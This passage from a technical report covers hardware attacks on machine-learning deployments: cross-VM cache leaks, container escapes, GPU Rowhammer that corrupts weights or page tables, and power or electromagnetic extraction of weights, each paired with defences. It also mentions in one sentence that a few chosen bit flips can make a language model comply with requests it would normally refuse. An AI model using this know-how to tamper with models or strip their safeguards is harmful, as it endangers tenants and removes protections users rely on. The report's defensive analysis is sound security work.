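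The attack uses that gap in two steps. First, the VM sends the hypervisor a request to look up an item with a number that is too high. The hypervisor's code rejects the number, but before the check finishes, the CPU predicts that the number will be valid and loads data from an address the attacker chose. Developers had considered this load harmless because the code does nothing else with the data, but it leaves the data in the level-1 cache. Second, the attacker's program on the other half of the core reads the data from that cache through L1TF. By following addresses in the hypervisor's memory, the attacker can find another VM's page tables and then read any byte of that VM's memory.

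On Google's cloud, Hertogh and colleagues needed 15 hours on average to steal a web server's private encryption key from another VM. They had no inside information about Google's systems, and Google's monitoring didn't notice the attack. VUSec, their research group in Amsterdam, adds that the attack also revealed which other customers were on the machine and which programs they were running. (All of those customers were the researchers themselves, who had rented the whole machine with Google's permission. Google confirmed that its shared machines use the same hardware and software.)

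The same method failed to reach other VMs on Amazon's cloud, where the researchers obtained only harmless information about the host. Amazon's hypervisor removes customers' sensitive data from its own address space, so the CPU can't load those data by mistake. This is good evidence that the hypervisor's design matters as much as the processor.

Google and Amazon have installed a fix for the hypervisor code that the attack used, and Google has added a broader defence. L1TF affects only Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation, so the firm can avoid it by choosing a newer server. On an older server, turning SMT off and clearing the level-1 cache every time a VM starts running would limit the attacker to reading its own data.

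Design C's private GPU gives little protection against attacks like *Rain*, because the prompts, answers and customers' login details are still in main memory. Such attacks could not reach weights that the serving program keeps only on the GPU, but many programs also keep a copy in main memory. Encrypted VMs offer further protection.

### Sandboxes and lightweight VMs

Several products combine the convenience of containers with a stronger barrier between container and host. gVisor, from Google, places a second kernel between the two. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. Kata Containers runs each container, or each group of related containers, in a small VM with its own Linux kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, is a hypervisor with very few simulated devices. Its developers reported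 in 2020 that it can start a VM in 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory per VM.

| | Kernel that handles system calls | How a program uses an NVIDIA GPU | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | Host's driver, through the toolkit | Almost none |
| gVisor | gVisor's, with some help from the host's | Host's driver, after gVisor checks the request | Slow system calls and file access |
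| Kata Containers | The VM's | Passthrough, with the driver inside the VM | Extra memory and start-up time |
| Firecracker | The VM's | No GPU passthrough in releases up to 2025 | Few devices to choose from |

gVisor gives less protection with a GPU than without one. It passes approved GPU requests to the host's driver, so an attacker can still exploit a driver flaw that those requests can trigger. It also doesn't remove the Container Toolkit. NVIDIA's version 1.20.1 fixed a toolkit hook that had prevented GPU containers from starting under gVisor, which shows that these containers still depend on such hooks. A flaw in a hook could therefore put the host at risk before gVisor has started the customer's program.

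Kata Containers puts the GPU driver inside the VM with the customer's program. An attacker who exploits the driver gains control of the VM's kernel but still has to get past the hypervisor and the IOMMU. For a GPU server with untrusted tenants, Kata is therefore a much better barrier than gVisor. The difference is smaller for a CPU-only model, because gVisor then has no GPU requests to pass on to the host.

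In 2019, Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long under gVisor and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor has become faster since, and inference, whose matrix arithmetic runs at normal speed, needs few of these operations. Even if the serving program made 1,000 system calls per token and each took an extra microsecond, that would add only 1 millisecond to a decoding step of about 50 milliseconds on the eight-channel CPU server.

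Start-up time also matters little to the firm. Reading 16 GB of weights from a disk at 3 GB per second takes more than five seconds, so an extra second to start a VM makes little difference on a server that then runs for weeks. The extra second matters more to a service that starts small models on demand and shuts them down after each request.

### Why providers still rely on containers

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and should not be the only one. It advises providers to assume that a flaw exists and to separate tenants with at least one strong barrier, such as a VM. Wiz sells security products, but its record supports the advice. It reports that similar escapes earlier gave it access to customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two services that run AI models.

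This advice holds despite the attack in *Rain*, which took experts 15 hours and worked only on older processors. NVIDIAScape, by contrast, gave attackers full control of the host as soon as a malicious container started.

Providers still use containers because they start quickly and most software for managing GPU clusters is designed for them. With one driver on the host, a provider can divide a card among several customers without licences for virtual GPUs and give an idle GPU to another customer within seconds. These savings matter because GPUs are expensive. Researchers quoted in SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* say that renting out shared hardware as efficiently as possible is part of the cloud business model.

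In *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (2025), Fly.io, a cloud company that runs its customers' programs in lightweight VMs, described the work and expense of using VMs instead of containers for its GPU service. It could have launched the service quickly with ordinary containers on a shared kernel, the arrangement that NVIDIA supports best. For security reasons, it instead spent months trying and failing to make NVIDIA's virtual GPUs work with its hypervisor, then offered whole cards through passthrough. It also paid for two large security reviews and kept GPU customers on separate servers, which were idle more often than its other servers.

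The firm should therefore ask the provider in design B whether each customer's container runs inside its own VM. If it does, another customer who escapes from a container is still confined to their own VM, and the firm can rent the cheaper GPU slice. If all the containers share the host's kernel, one malicious container image could expose the firm's weights and its customers' prompts. The firm would then do better to rent a whole card in a VM, even at about twice the price.

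## Bit flips in CPU and GPU memory

A virtual machine limits which memory addresses a tenant can use, but two tenants' data can still occupy neighbouring rows of the same memory chip. A program that reads its own rows fast enough can change bits in the rows next to them, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to corrupt a model's weights or to rewrite the tables that keep tenants apart.

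Rowhammer has affected CPU memory for more than a decade. Researchers first produced it on a separate graphics card in 2025, and in 2026 they used it to take over a computer that had the recommended protections switched on.

### How reading one row changes another

CPUs and GPUs both use DRAM as their main memory. DRAM stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, which are grouped into banks. To read anything in a row, the chip must open the whole row and copy it into a buffer. Each bank has one buffer, so a program that alternates between two rows of a bank makes the chip open both repeatedly.

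Opening a row slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and lets some of their charge leak away. The chip normally makes up for leakage by refreshing every row, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. If a row is opened often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it loses so much charge that its bit flips.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite bit-flip thresholds of about 139,000 row openings for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power memory in phones. They measured about 11,000 for GDDR6. Newer chips have smaller cells packed more tightly, so their bits flip after fewer openings. A bank can open a row roughly every 45 nanoseconds, so 11,000 openings take about half a millisecond.

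Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), in which the memory chip tracks rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows, so attackers evade TRR by opening many decoy rows as well. Opening the decoys takes time, but leaves enough for the attack to work. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) puts the maximum for a GDDR6 bank at about 500,000 openings between refreshes, so an attack that cycles through 24 rows can open each one about 21,000 times.

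### What one wrong bit does to a weight

In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, a weight has a sign bit $s$, a five-bit exponent $e$ and a ten-bit fraction $m$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

A weight of 0.5 has $e = 14$, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight by only 0.0005.

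The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. In float16, flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 65,536, or produces infinity or an invalid number if the weight's absolute value is 1 or more. A neuron adds up many products, so one that is tens of thousands of times too large dominates the sum. The error then reaches every neuron in the next layer. Llama-3 uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, where the same flip turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

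The damage requires a flip from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues found 379 flips on one card, and 347 of them went in that direction.

Eight-bit integer weights are much more robust. Each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a scale factor. With a scale of 1/128, the format stores 0.5 as 64. Flipping the top bit gives −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. This value is still within the range of the network's other weights, and a single error of this size usually has little effect.

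The scale factors are still vulnerable. In llama.cpp's standard eight-bit format, 32 weights share one 16-bit floating-point scale, and a flip in its top exponent bit would ruin all 32. But only one bit in 272 is a top exponent bit, compared with one in 16 for 16-bit weights, so a random flip is 17 times less likely to hit one.

### Flips in CPU memory

The early bit-flip attacks on neural networks targeted main memory. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues found that most of the networks they studied had at least one weight where flipping a single bit cut the network's accuracy by over 90%. A year later, Yao and colleagues described DeepHammer, which used a chain of chosen flips to reduce eight-bit networks to random guessing. Flips can also change a model's behaviour without making it useless. *PrisonBreak* (2025) reports that 25 or fewer chosen flips can make a language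 model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

DeepHammer used DDR3 memory, which servers no longer use, but newer memory is also vulnerable. *Blacksmith* (2022) produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4. Servers usually have memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect or repair errors, but *ECC.fail* (2025) showed exploitable flips on DDR4 servers that had it. Phoenix, an attack disclosed in September 2025, caused exploitable flips in DDR5 modules, whose chips have built-in error correction, and gained root access (full administrator rights) in under two minutes.

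A CPU-only server is therefore exposed too, although these recent attacks targeted the operating system's data rather than a language model. An accelerator that shares the CPU's memory can also hammer it. *Grand Pwning Unit* (2018) flipped bits in a phone's main memory from its integrated GPU.

### The first flips on a graphics card

Hammering a separate graphics card's memory is harder than hammering main memory. NVIDIA doesn't document which addresses map to which rows, so Lin and colleagues had to work out the mapping from access times. A single thread is also too slow, because a read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with 60 on a CPU. GPUHammer used many threads at once and opened rows about five times as often as a single thread could.

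The researchers tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 that some cloud providers also rent out, with ECC turned off. They found eight bit flips in the four memory banks they hammered. These were enough to attack five image-recognition networks, reducing accuracy by 56% to 80% with a single flip in the top exponent bit of one weight. The attacker has to share the card with the victim, for instance through time-slicing, and get the victim's weights into the memory location where the flip occurs.

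In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. It added that the risk depends on the memory, the platform and the system's settings, according to The Hacker News (2025).

### From damaged weights to other tenants' data

In 2026, three research teams used bit flips to attack the GPU's page tables, which normally keep tenants' memory separate. NVIDIA cards store these tables in the same GPU memory as program data, so bit flips can corrupt them too.

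Suppose an entry in the attacker's own page table points to a page at physical address 5 GB. If the address bit that represents 16 MB flips from 0 to 1, the entry points to 5 GB plus 16 MB instead. The attacker's program then reaches a different page through the same virtual address.

Because a random page would be of little use, the attacker arranges memory so that the changed entry points to a page holding another part of the attacker's page table. After one successful flip, and with no further hammering, the program can edit its own address translations like ordinary data and give itself an address for any page on the card, including pages with other tenants' prompts and weights.

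| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips found | Host takeover with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | One RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Not attempted |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards | 1,032 per GB on average | No |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | One RTX A6000 | 34 in six banks | Yes |

GDDRHammer provides the best evidence of how common the weakness is, because Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards. They found 16 vulnerable, with between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. On one machine, they ran the complete attack 100 times, starting from a flip they had already located. The attack took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of the GPU's and CPU's memory.

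In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the page directory, the level above the page tables, to make the GPU use a forged table. They found most of their flips on an RTX 3060, a common card for home computers. Tom's Hardware reports the count for the A6000.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that only 9 of their 34 bit flips were in a useful position within a page-table entry. Each card has different weak cells, so an attacker first has to search the target card, which took about three hours per useful flip. The attack then took less than 20 seconds and could run while other programs used the card.

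The team used this access to steal encryption keys from another program on the same GPU. Each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, and the attack succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The team also copied weights from a language-model server, where they stay in memory for weeks and give an attacker plenty of time to copy them.

The firm in the example has the most to lose from this kind of access. A program with a changed page table can read the 16 GB of weights directly, while timing attacks on a shared GPU would take months to leak them.

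### One changed instruction in a library

An attacker who can write to all of GPU memory can also change the code the GPU runs. GPUBreach altered cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. It replaced one branch instruction, which decides what the program does next, with an instruction that does nothing.

| Image network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.68% | 0.12% |
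| VGG16 | 72.20% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.28% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.90% | 0.10% |

The networks choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would achieve 0.1% accuracy. They kept running and gave valid-looking answers, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

The library contained 5,436 candidate branches, and 1,000 attempts with randomly chosen ones found none that ruined every network. A systematic search, which disabled large blocks of code and then smaller ones, found one that did in under two hours. The attacker can run this search in advance on another machine but has to know which library version the victim uses.

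Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy because a check of the weights would not detect it, but users would complain within minutes if a service's answers suddenly became random. The result also covers only image networks. Language models use matrices of other shapes, for which cuBLAS may use different routines, so the same change might not harm them.

An operator can detect both kinds of damage by regularly sending the model a few test inputs with known answers. This takes almost no compute, but it doesn't reveal an attacker who only reads memory.

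### Why the IOMMU didn't protect the host

A GPU page-table entry also has a field that indicates whether the page is in the card's memory or the host's. An attacker who changes this field can make the card access host memory, within any limits the IOMMU sets. With the IOMMU off, GDDRHammer and GeForge let an attacker read and write all of the host's memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that GPUBreach, unlike the other two, works with the IOMMU on.

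The IOMMU has to let the card write to some host memory, because the driver and the card exchange messages there. Normally, only the card's management hardware writes the card's messages, and the driver treats them as valid. GPUBreach used its control of the page tables to write false messages. One message's stated length exceeded the size of the driver's buffer, and the driver copied it without checking. The copy overwrote other data in the driver, which let the attacker change values in the operating system's kernel and gain root access.

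The IOMMU worked as intended in this attack, since the card never wrote outside its permitted area. It checks where a device writes, but it can't check whether the driver safely handles what the device writes. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used data from the card without proper checks. Adding those checks would close this path to the host without new hardware, but the attacker would still have access to all of the GPU's memory.

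The takeover also requires knowing the kernel's location in memory, which the researchers assumed the attacker could learn through a separate side channel. The GPU needed a reset afterwards. They showed the whole attack with real flips only on the A6000. On a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, where they observed no flips, they simulated the flips and confirmed that the attack on the driver worked.

In design B, a co-tenant who succeeds controls the whole server, because the containers share the host's driver. In design C, an attacker who hammers their own rented card should gain control only of their own VM, because the driver runs there.

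### What ECC costs

ECC on these cards appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. That is enough to repair one wrong bit in each group and detect two. If three or more bits are wrong, the repair can go wrong and leave bad data that look correct.

The extra bytes take up 6.25% of the card's memory, leaving 45 GB of an A6000's 48 GB. Programs run up to 10% slower, and Hu and colleagues cite a bandwidth loss of up to 12%. A 12% loss from the A6000's 768 GB per second would lower the maximum decoding speed of the firm's 16 GB model from 48 tokens per second to about 42.

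Many operators leave ECC off to avoid this slowdown. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. On a shared GDDR6 card, ECC is worth losing a tenth of the speed because it stops all the attacks described above, though it doesn't stop the most recent one.

### Defeating ECC with more flips

ECC works well while flips are rare, because two of them seldom fall in the same 16 bytes. If $n$ flips are scattered at random over $N$ groups of 16 bytes, the expected number of pairs in one group is about

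$$\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

GDDRHammer found 379 flips in four banks of an A6000. Those banks contain about 34 million groups, so the formula gives 0.002 expected pairs, and ECC would almost certainly have repaired every flip. But the expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so 100 times as many flips would produce 10,000 times as many pairs.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) achieved an increase of this size in *GPUThor*. Earlier attacks opened the rows next to the target about as often as the decoys. GPUThor opened them several times as often by spreading the reads across groups of threads so that the GPU could not merge them. The researchers also found that the memory's TRR defence acts much less often than earlier work had assumed, which gave them more time between interventions.

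| Card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| RTX A6000 with GDDRHammer, for comparison | 758 |

On the A5000, 94,389 flips fell in four banks with about 17 million groups. The formula predicts 266 pairs, and Lin and colleagues found 306. Across all four cards, they found 387 pairs that ECC could detect but not repair, and two groups with three flips.

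They took these counts with ECC off, then repeated the attack on the A6000 with ECC on, which caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The card also replaces the damaged row with a spare. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 in total, it reports itself as defective, so a hostile tenant could get a healthy card taken out of service.

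The attack also gained root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Triple bit flips can get past ECC. Double flips were also usable, because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after detecting the error, and the attacker's program could use the changed page-table entry during that time.

ECC is still worth having because it repairs most bit flips and makes unrepaired ones much rarer. It also counts the repairs, and any user can read the count with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool. A healthy card rarely has errors to repair, so a count that rises every hour is a good reason to remove a tenant and inspect the machine.

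### Which cards are at risk

All the flips in these studies occurred on GDDR6 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Not every such card is vulnerable. One of the 17 A6000 cards in the GDDRHammer study showed no flips.

None of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards showed bit flips either. Hu and colleagues list the cards' memory as GDDR6X, a faster variant of GDDR6, but NVIDIA lists it as GDDR6. If NVIDIA is right, the newer cards may resist bit flips because their memory has better defences, not because it is a different type.

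Large data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips. Nobody appears to have published a successful Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. The GPUHammer website reports no bit flips on an A100. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA said in response to GPUThor that the same patterns produced no flips on the HBM2e and GDDR6X devices tested.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the researchers had tuned those patterns to GDDR6. An attack usually has to fit the defences of a particular memory chip, and GPUThor produced hundreds of times as many flips as earlier attacks on the same model of card. Researchers have also flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 openings, in laboratory tests with an FPGA. HBM3 has error correction built into its chips, as DDR5 does. This makes an attack harder, but attacks on DDR5 have succeeded despite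 it.

It is also unknown whether GPUBreach would work across MIG partitions. It doesn't work on time-sliced vGPUs, where NVIDIA disables a memory feature the attack needs. GDDRHammer doesn't use that feature, so a vGPU isn't a general defence against Rowhammer.

### What manufacturers, providers and tenants can do

NVIDIA's main advice has been to use ECC. Its 2025 notice says that cards from several generations may be affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips. After the GPUBreach team reported its findings in November 2025, NVIDIA said it might update the notice. Google paid the team a $600 reward. The GPUThor team informed NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked the team to wait until 25 August to publish. The provider of the team's three cloud cards didn't let customers turn on ECC.

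A driver update could place page tables far from users' data, so that programs can't hammer the rows next to them. The driver would need an accurate map of the rows, because Hu and colleagues found that neighbouring addresses aren't always physically adjacent. New memory chips could count how often each row opens and refresh its neighbours before bits flip. Standards for such counters exist, but they don't help cards already in use.

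Until better defences arrive, a tenant's best protection is not to share the card. In design B, the firm should refuse a slice of a GDDR6 card, even with ECC on, and ask for a slice of an HBM card instead. In design C, nobody else can hammer the card's memory during the rental. In all three designs, the firm shares the server's main memory with other tenants. It can ask for ECC on that memory and look for a provider that keeps different customers' data out of neighbouring rows. Researchers have demonstrated this technique, but few providers advertise it.

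## Power use, electromagnetic emissions and memory traffic

Someone who holds a device can attack the model inside it without running any software. Cameras, phones, cars and medical scanners run neural networks in places where a competitor or a dishonest employee can open the case and take measurements. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it processes, so enough measurements can reveal a network's weights. Researchers have done this for small networks and for single layers of larger ones, but nobody appears to have extracted a large language model this way.

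### Why a working chip leaks

A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire. Changing a wire from 0 to 1 takes a little charge from the power supply, while leaving it unchanged takes almost none, so an instruction that changes twenty wires draws more current than one that changes five. The current creates a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. A recording of the current or the magnetic field during one run of the program is called a trace.

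Some simple microcontrollers set their data wires to 0 before each instruction. The power needed to load a value is then roughly proportional to how many of its bits are 1. On a GPU, a new value often overwrites an old one in a register, and the power depends on how many bits differ between the two.

Every chip built from ordinary transistors leaks information through its power use and electromagnetic emissions. Using an accelerator instead of a CPU changes how hard that signal is to read.

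### Reading the layers from one trace

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) ran small networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit chip and a 32-bit Arm chip. They opened the 8-bit chip's package to get a clearer signal for their probe.

The researchers could count the neurons by eye in a single trace, because a neuron's series of multiplications produces a different pattern from the activation function that follows. They could identify the activation function from its running time, which averaged 6 microseconds for ReLU, 185 for tanh, 189 for sigmoid and 814 for softmax. The times for tanh and sigmoid vary differently with the input, so a series of measurements separates them despite their similar averages.

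### Recovering a weight from many traces

The weights are harder to see. To find one, the attacker feeds the network known inputs and records the power as the chip multiplies each input by the secret weight. For every possible weight, the attacker predicts how many 1s each product would contain in binary. The best guess is the weight whose predictions correlate most closely with the measured power.

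In this invented example, the secret weight is a small whole number and the attacker considers four candidates:

| Known input | Measured power | 1s if weight is 3 | If 5 | If 7 | If 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 16.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 21.7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 | 18.2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 17.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.62 |

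With an input of 9 and a weight of 7, the product is 63, or 111111 in binary, which has six 1s. The power was also highest for that input. Over all six inputs, only the predictions for 7 follow the power closely, so the attacker keeps 7. A weight of 14 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of 1s. The attacker can tell such weights apart by also predicting the running total to which the chip adds the product.

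Batina and colleagues used 1,000 traces per experiment on the 8-bit chip. The network's weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, but the researchers tried only values between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. On the Arm chip, they needed about twice as many traces, which took less than a minute longer to collect.

The attack proceeds layer by layer. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer. The same method finds the boundaries between layers. The attacker tries to recover a neuron's weights twice, once with the current layer's inputs and once with its outputs. The attempt with the higher correlation shows whether the neuron belongs to the current layer or the next one.

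A recovered weight can be useful without being exact. In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 instead of 0.89. But Horváth, Lauret and colleagues found in simulations that such errors spread from layer to layer, because a wrong weight gives the attacker wrong inputs for the next layer. The largest network that Batina and colleagues present has three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons, which is too small to show how serious the problem would be in a deep network.

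An attacker who already knows the weights can reverse the method to recover a private input. The first layer multiplies each input value by many different weights, so a single trace contains many measurements of the same unknown number. Batina and colleagues needed about 20 multiplications per input value. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues imagine a hospital employee hiding a probe in a portable ultrasound machine. The method would suit that scenario because one trace may be enough, and each patient's image passes through the network only once.

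### What parallel arithmetic changes

A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time, while an accelerator does many at once and the probe picks up their combined signal. If $N$ independent multiplications contribute equally, the correlation between one of them and the total is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with $1/\rho^2$, and so with $N$, the number of simultaneous multiplications. A hundred multiplications at once would require about a hundred times as many traces as one. Averaging can still reveal the target's signal.

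Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues tested this in *BarraCUDA* (2023) on two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, which manufacturers build into cameras and robots. They removed the heatsinks and placed a probe between capacitors in the boards' power-supply circuits, so they didn't have to open the chip. They knew the network's architecture and had an identical device for practice. Because GPU threads don't always run at exactly the same moment, they had to align the traces before comparing them.

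On the Jetson Nano, researchers recovered 16-bit weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image network. Some weights required up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect. The same traces can be reused for every weight, but the analysis took about six minutes per weight. EfficientNet's smallest version has about 5.3 million weights, so extracting them all would take about 60 years on one GPU or three weeks on a thousand. At the same rate, an 8-billion-weight model would take a thousand GPUs 91 years.

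The attack on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which used 8-bit weights, needed only about 300,000 traces on average. But the Orin Nano's GPU multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results in a single instruction, so in most layers the attacker has to guess four weights together. This raises the number of candidates from 256 to 4.3 billion. The researchers extracted only the first layer of the test network, which avoided this problem because it had just one input channel.

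An attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of the four to zero. This worked on a network with a single fully connected layer, but it is harder in a deep network, where the attacker doesn't directly control the inputs to later layers.

Larger batches gave little protection. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images together, it ran 14 times as many threads, but 500,000 traces were still enough for the attack to succeed. The GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra threads ran later instead of adding to the noise.

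Horvath and colleagues expect the method to work on desktop and data-centre GPUs too, but they didn't test any. These GPUs have many more cores, so an attacker might need several probes to cover them. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but a drone maker can't do that after selling the drone.

### Other accelerators and greater distances

Google's Edge TPU is a low-power chip for running 8-bit networks in small devices. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024) used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the configuration of every layer in the network it was running, including each layer's type, size and activation function. They compared the victim's signal with templates, which were recordings of layers whose settings they knew. They built the templates during the attack, so the method also works on network designs the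 attacker has never seen.

The reported accuracy is 99.91%, and the tests included well-known image networks such as ResNet-50. If that figure is per layer, the attacker would get every layer of a 100-layer network right about 91% of the time. The attack doesn't recover the weights. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack on the same chip that recovers private inputs.

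FPGA accelerators have leaked weights as well as architectures. Several early attacks targeted simple designs running at about 25 MHz, but Gongye and colleagues recovered 8-bit weights from a commercial accelerator running at 320 MHz. The manufacturer encrypts the accelerator's design, which hides the circuit from customers but doesn't stop it from leaking information while it computes. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI*, used power traces to identify the layers of a small network on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design. They were over 95% accurate even with Linux running in the background.

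| Platform | What attackers recovered | Traces | Position of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (Batina and colleagues) | Structure and weights of tiny networks | About 1,000 to 2,000 | Next to the chip, with the package open on the 8-bit model |
| Jetson Nano (Horvath and colleagues) | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million | Between nearby capacitors |
| Jetson Orin Nano (Horvath and colleagues) | 316 weights from one layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Between nearby capacitors |
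| Edge TPU (*TPUXtract*) | Settings of all layers, no weights | Not comparable | On the chip's surface |
| NVDLA on an FPGA (Gupta and colleagues) | Settings of a small network's layers, no weights | Not comparable | In the test board's power supply |

In all the attacks that recovered weights from microcontrollers and GPUs, the probe was right beside the chip or its power circuit. Attackers can learn the sequence of layers from farther away, because a layer lasts much longer than a multiplication and produces a stronger pattern. In 2021, Maia and colleagues identified a GPU's layers with a cheap magnetic sensor on its power cable. A year later, Liang and colleagues identified layers from a distance and through obstacles.

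### Reading addresses instead of data

An accelerator with too little memory of its own keeps weights and intermediate results in separate memory chips. Someone who monitors the connection can see which addresses the accelerator reads and writes, even if the data is encrypted. These addresses alone are enough to reveal a network's structure. Other attacks use devices on the memory bus to defeat protected environments on servers.

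A layer writes its outputs to memory, and the next layer reads them. When the accelerator starts reading addresses that it has just written, a new layer has begun. The number of addresses gives the sizes of the layer's inputs, outputs and weights. For a layer with square filters $F$ numbers wide, $C$ input channels, $D$ output channels and an output image $W$ numbers wide,

$$\text{weights} = F^2 C D, \qquad \text{outputs} = W^2 D.$$

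A channel is one of the image-like grids of numbers that a layer reads or writes. Suppose the attacker knows from the previous layer that the input has $C = 64$ channels, and counts 36,864 weights and 200,704 outputs. Then $F^2 D = 576$, where $F$ is the filter width and $D$ is the number of output channels. Only four combinations of whole numbers fit both counts: filters of width 3, 6, 12 or 24, with output images of width 56, 112, 224 or 448, respectively. If the input image was 56 wide, an ordinary layer wouldn't enlarge it, so the filters must be 3 wide and $D$ must be 64.

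Hua and colleagues used this kind of analysis in 2018 to reconstruct two image networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet. They also inferred information about weights on an accelerator that saves memory traffic by not writing zeros. If only one input $x$ is nonzero, a neuron followed by ReLU outputs zero whenever $wx + b$ is negative. The attacker varies $x$ until the number of writes changes. If this happens at $x = 0.4$, then $0.4w + b = 0$, so $w = -2.5b$, which gives only the ratio of weight to bias. To find the actual values, the attacker must also control the threshold below which the accelerator drops a number.

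The practical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Gupta and colleagues point out that Hua's team recorded the addresses with a hidden circuit inside an accelerator it had built itself, instead of tapping the memory of a commercial product. Tapping is also much harder on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the processor.

The addresses of a language model's embedding lookups could also reveal text, as in the cache attacks, and the same defence, reading the whole table, would hide them. To hide the structure, the accelerator would have to add false traffic, like the data-independent traffic in the design by Banerjee and colleagues.

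### Voltage sensors inside an FPGA

An attacker can sometimes measure power through software or circuits already on the chip. On an FPGA, a tenant can build a sensor from ordinary logic. The sensor sends a signal through a long chain of logic elements and counts how many it passes in one clock cycle. When a neighbouring circuit draws a lot of current, the voltage dips, which slows the signal, so it passes fewer elements. All circuits on the FPGA share one power network, so keeping tenants in separate areas of the chip doesn't prevent this.

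Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, used such sensors to recover images and audio that a neighbouring accelerator was processing. He trained generative networks to reconstruct the inputs from voltage measurements. The attacks worked on different copies of the hardware, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one FPGA and use it on another. They also revealed how the accelerator divided each layer's work among its arithmetic units.

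This attack requires the attacker and the victim to share an FPGA. The largest clouds rent out whole FPGAs, so it is more realistic for a product that combines circuits from several suppliers. A supplier could hide a sensor in a video decoder, for example. Checking the design for unusual circuits helps against the crudest sensors, but others are hard to distinguish from ordinary logic.

A supplier of weights could also make the leak worse. Meyers trained networks so that their power use revealed the output label, without changing the hardware. A customer who tested only the network's accuracy might not notice the leak.

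CPUs have built-in energy counters that can serve the same purpose. Mohammadi and colleagues cite DeepTheft, an attack that infers a model's architecture from a CPU's power use. Since 2020, Linux has by default let only administrators read Intel's counters, which closes the easiest route for a co-tenant at no cost in speed. (Power gating in AMX is a separate problem, because the attacker observes it as a delay.)

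### What masking and shuffling cost

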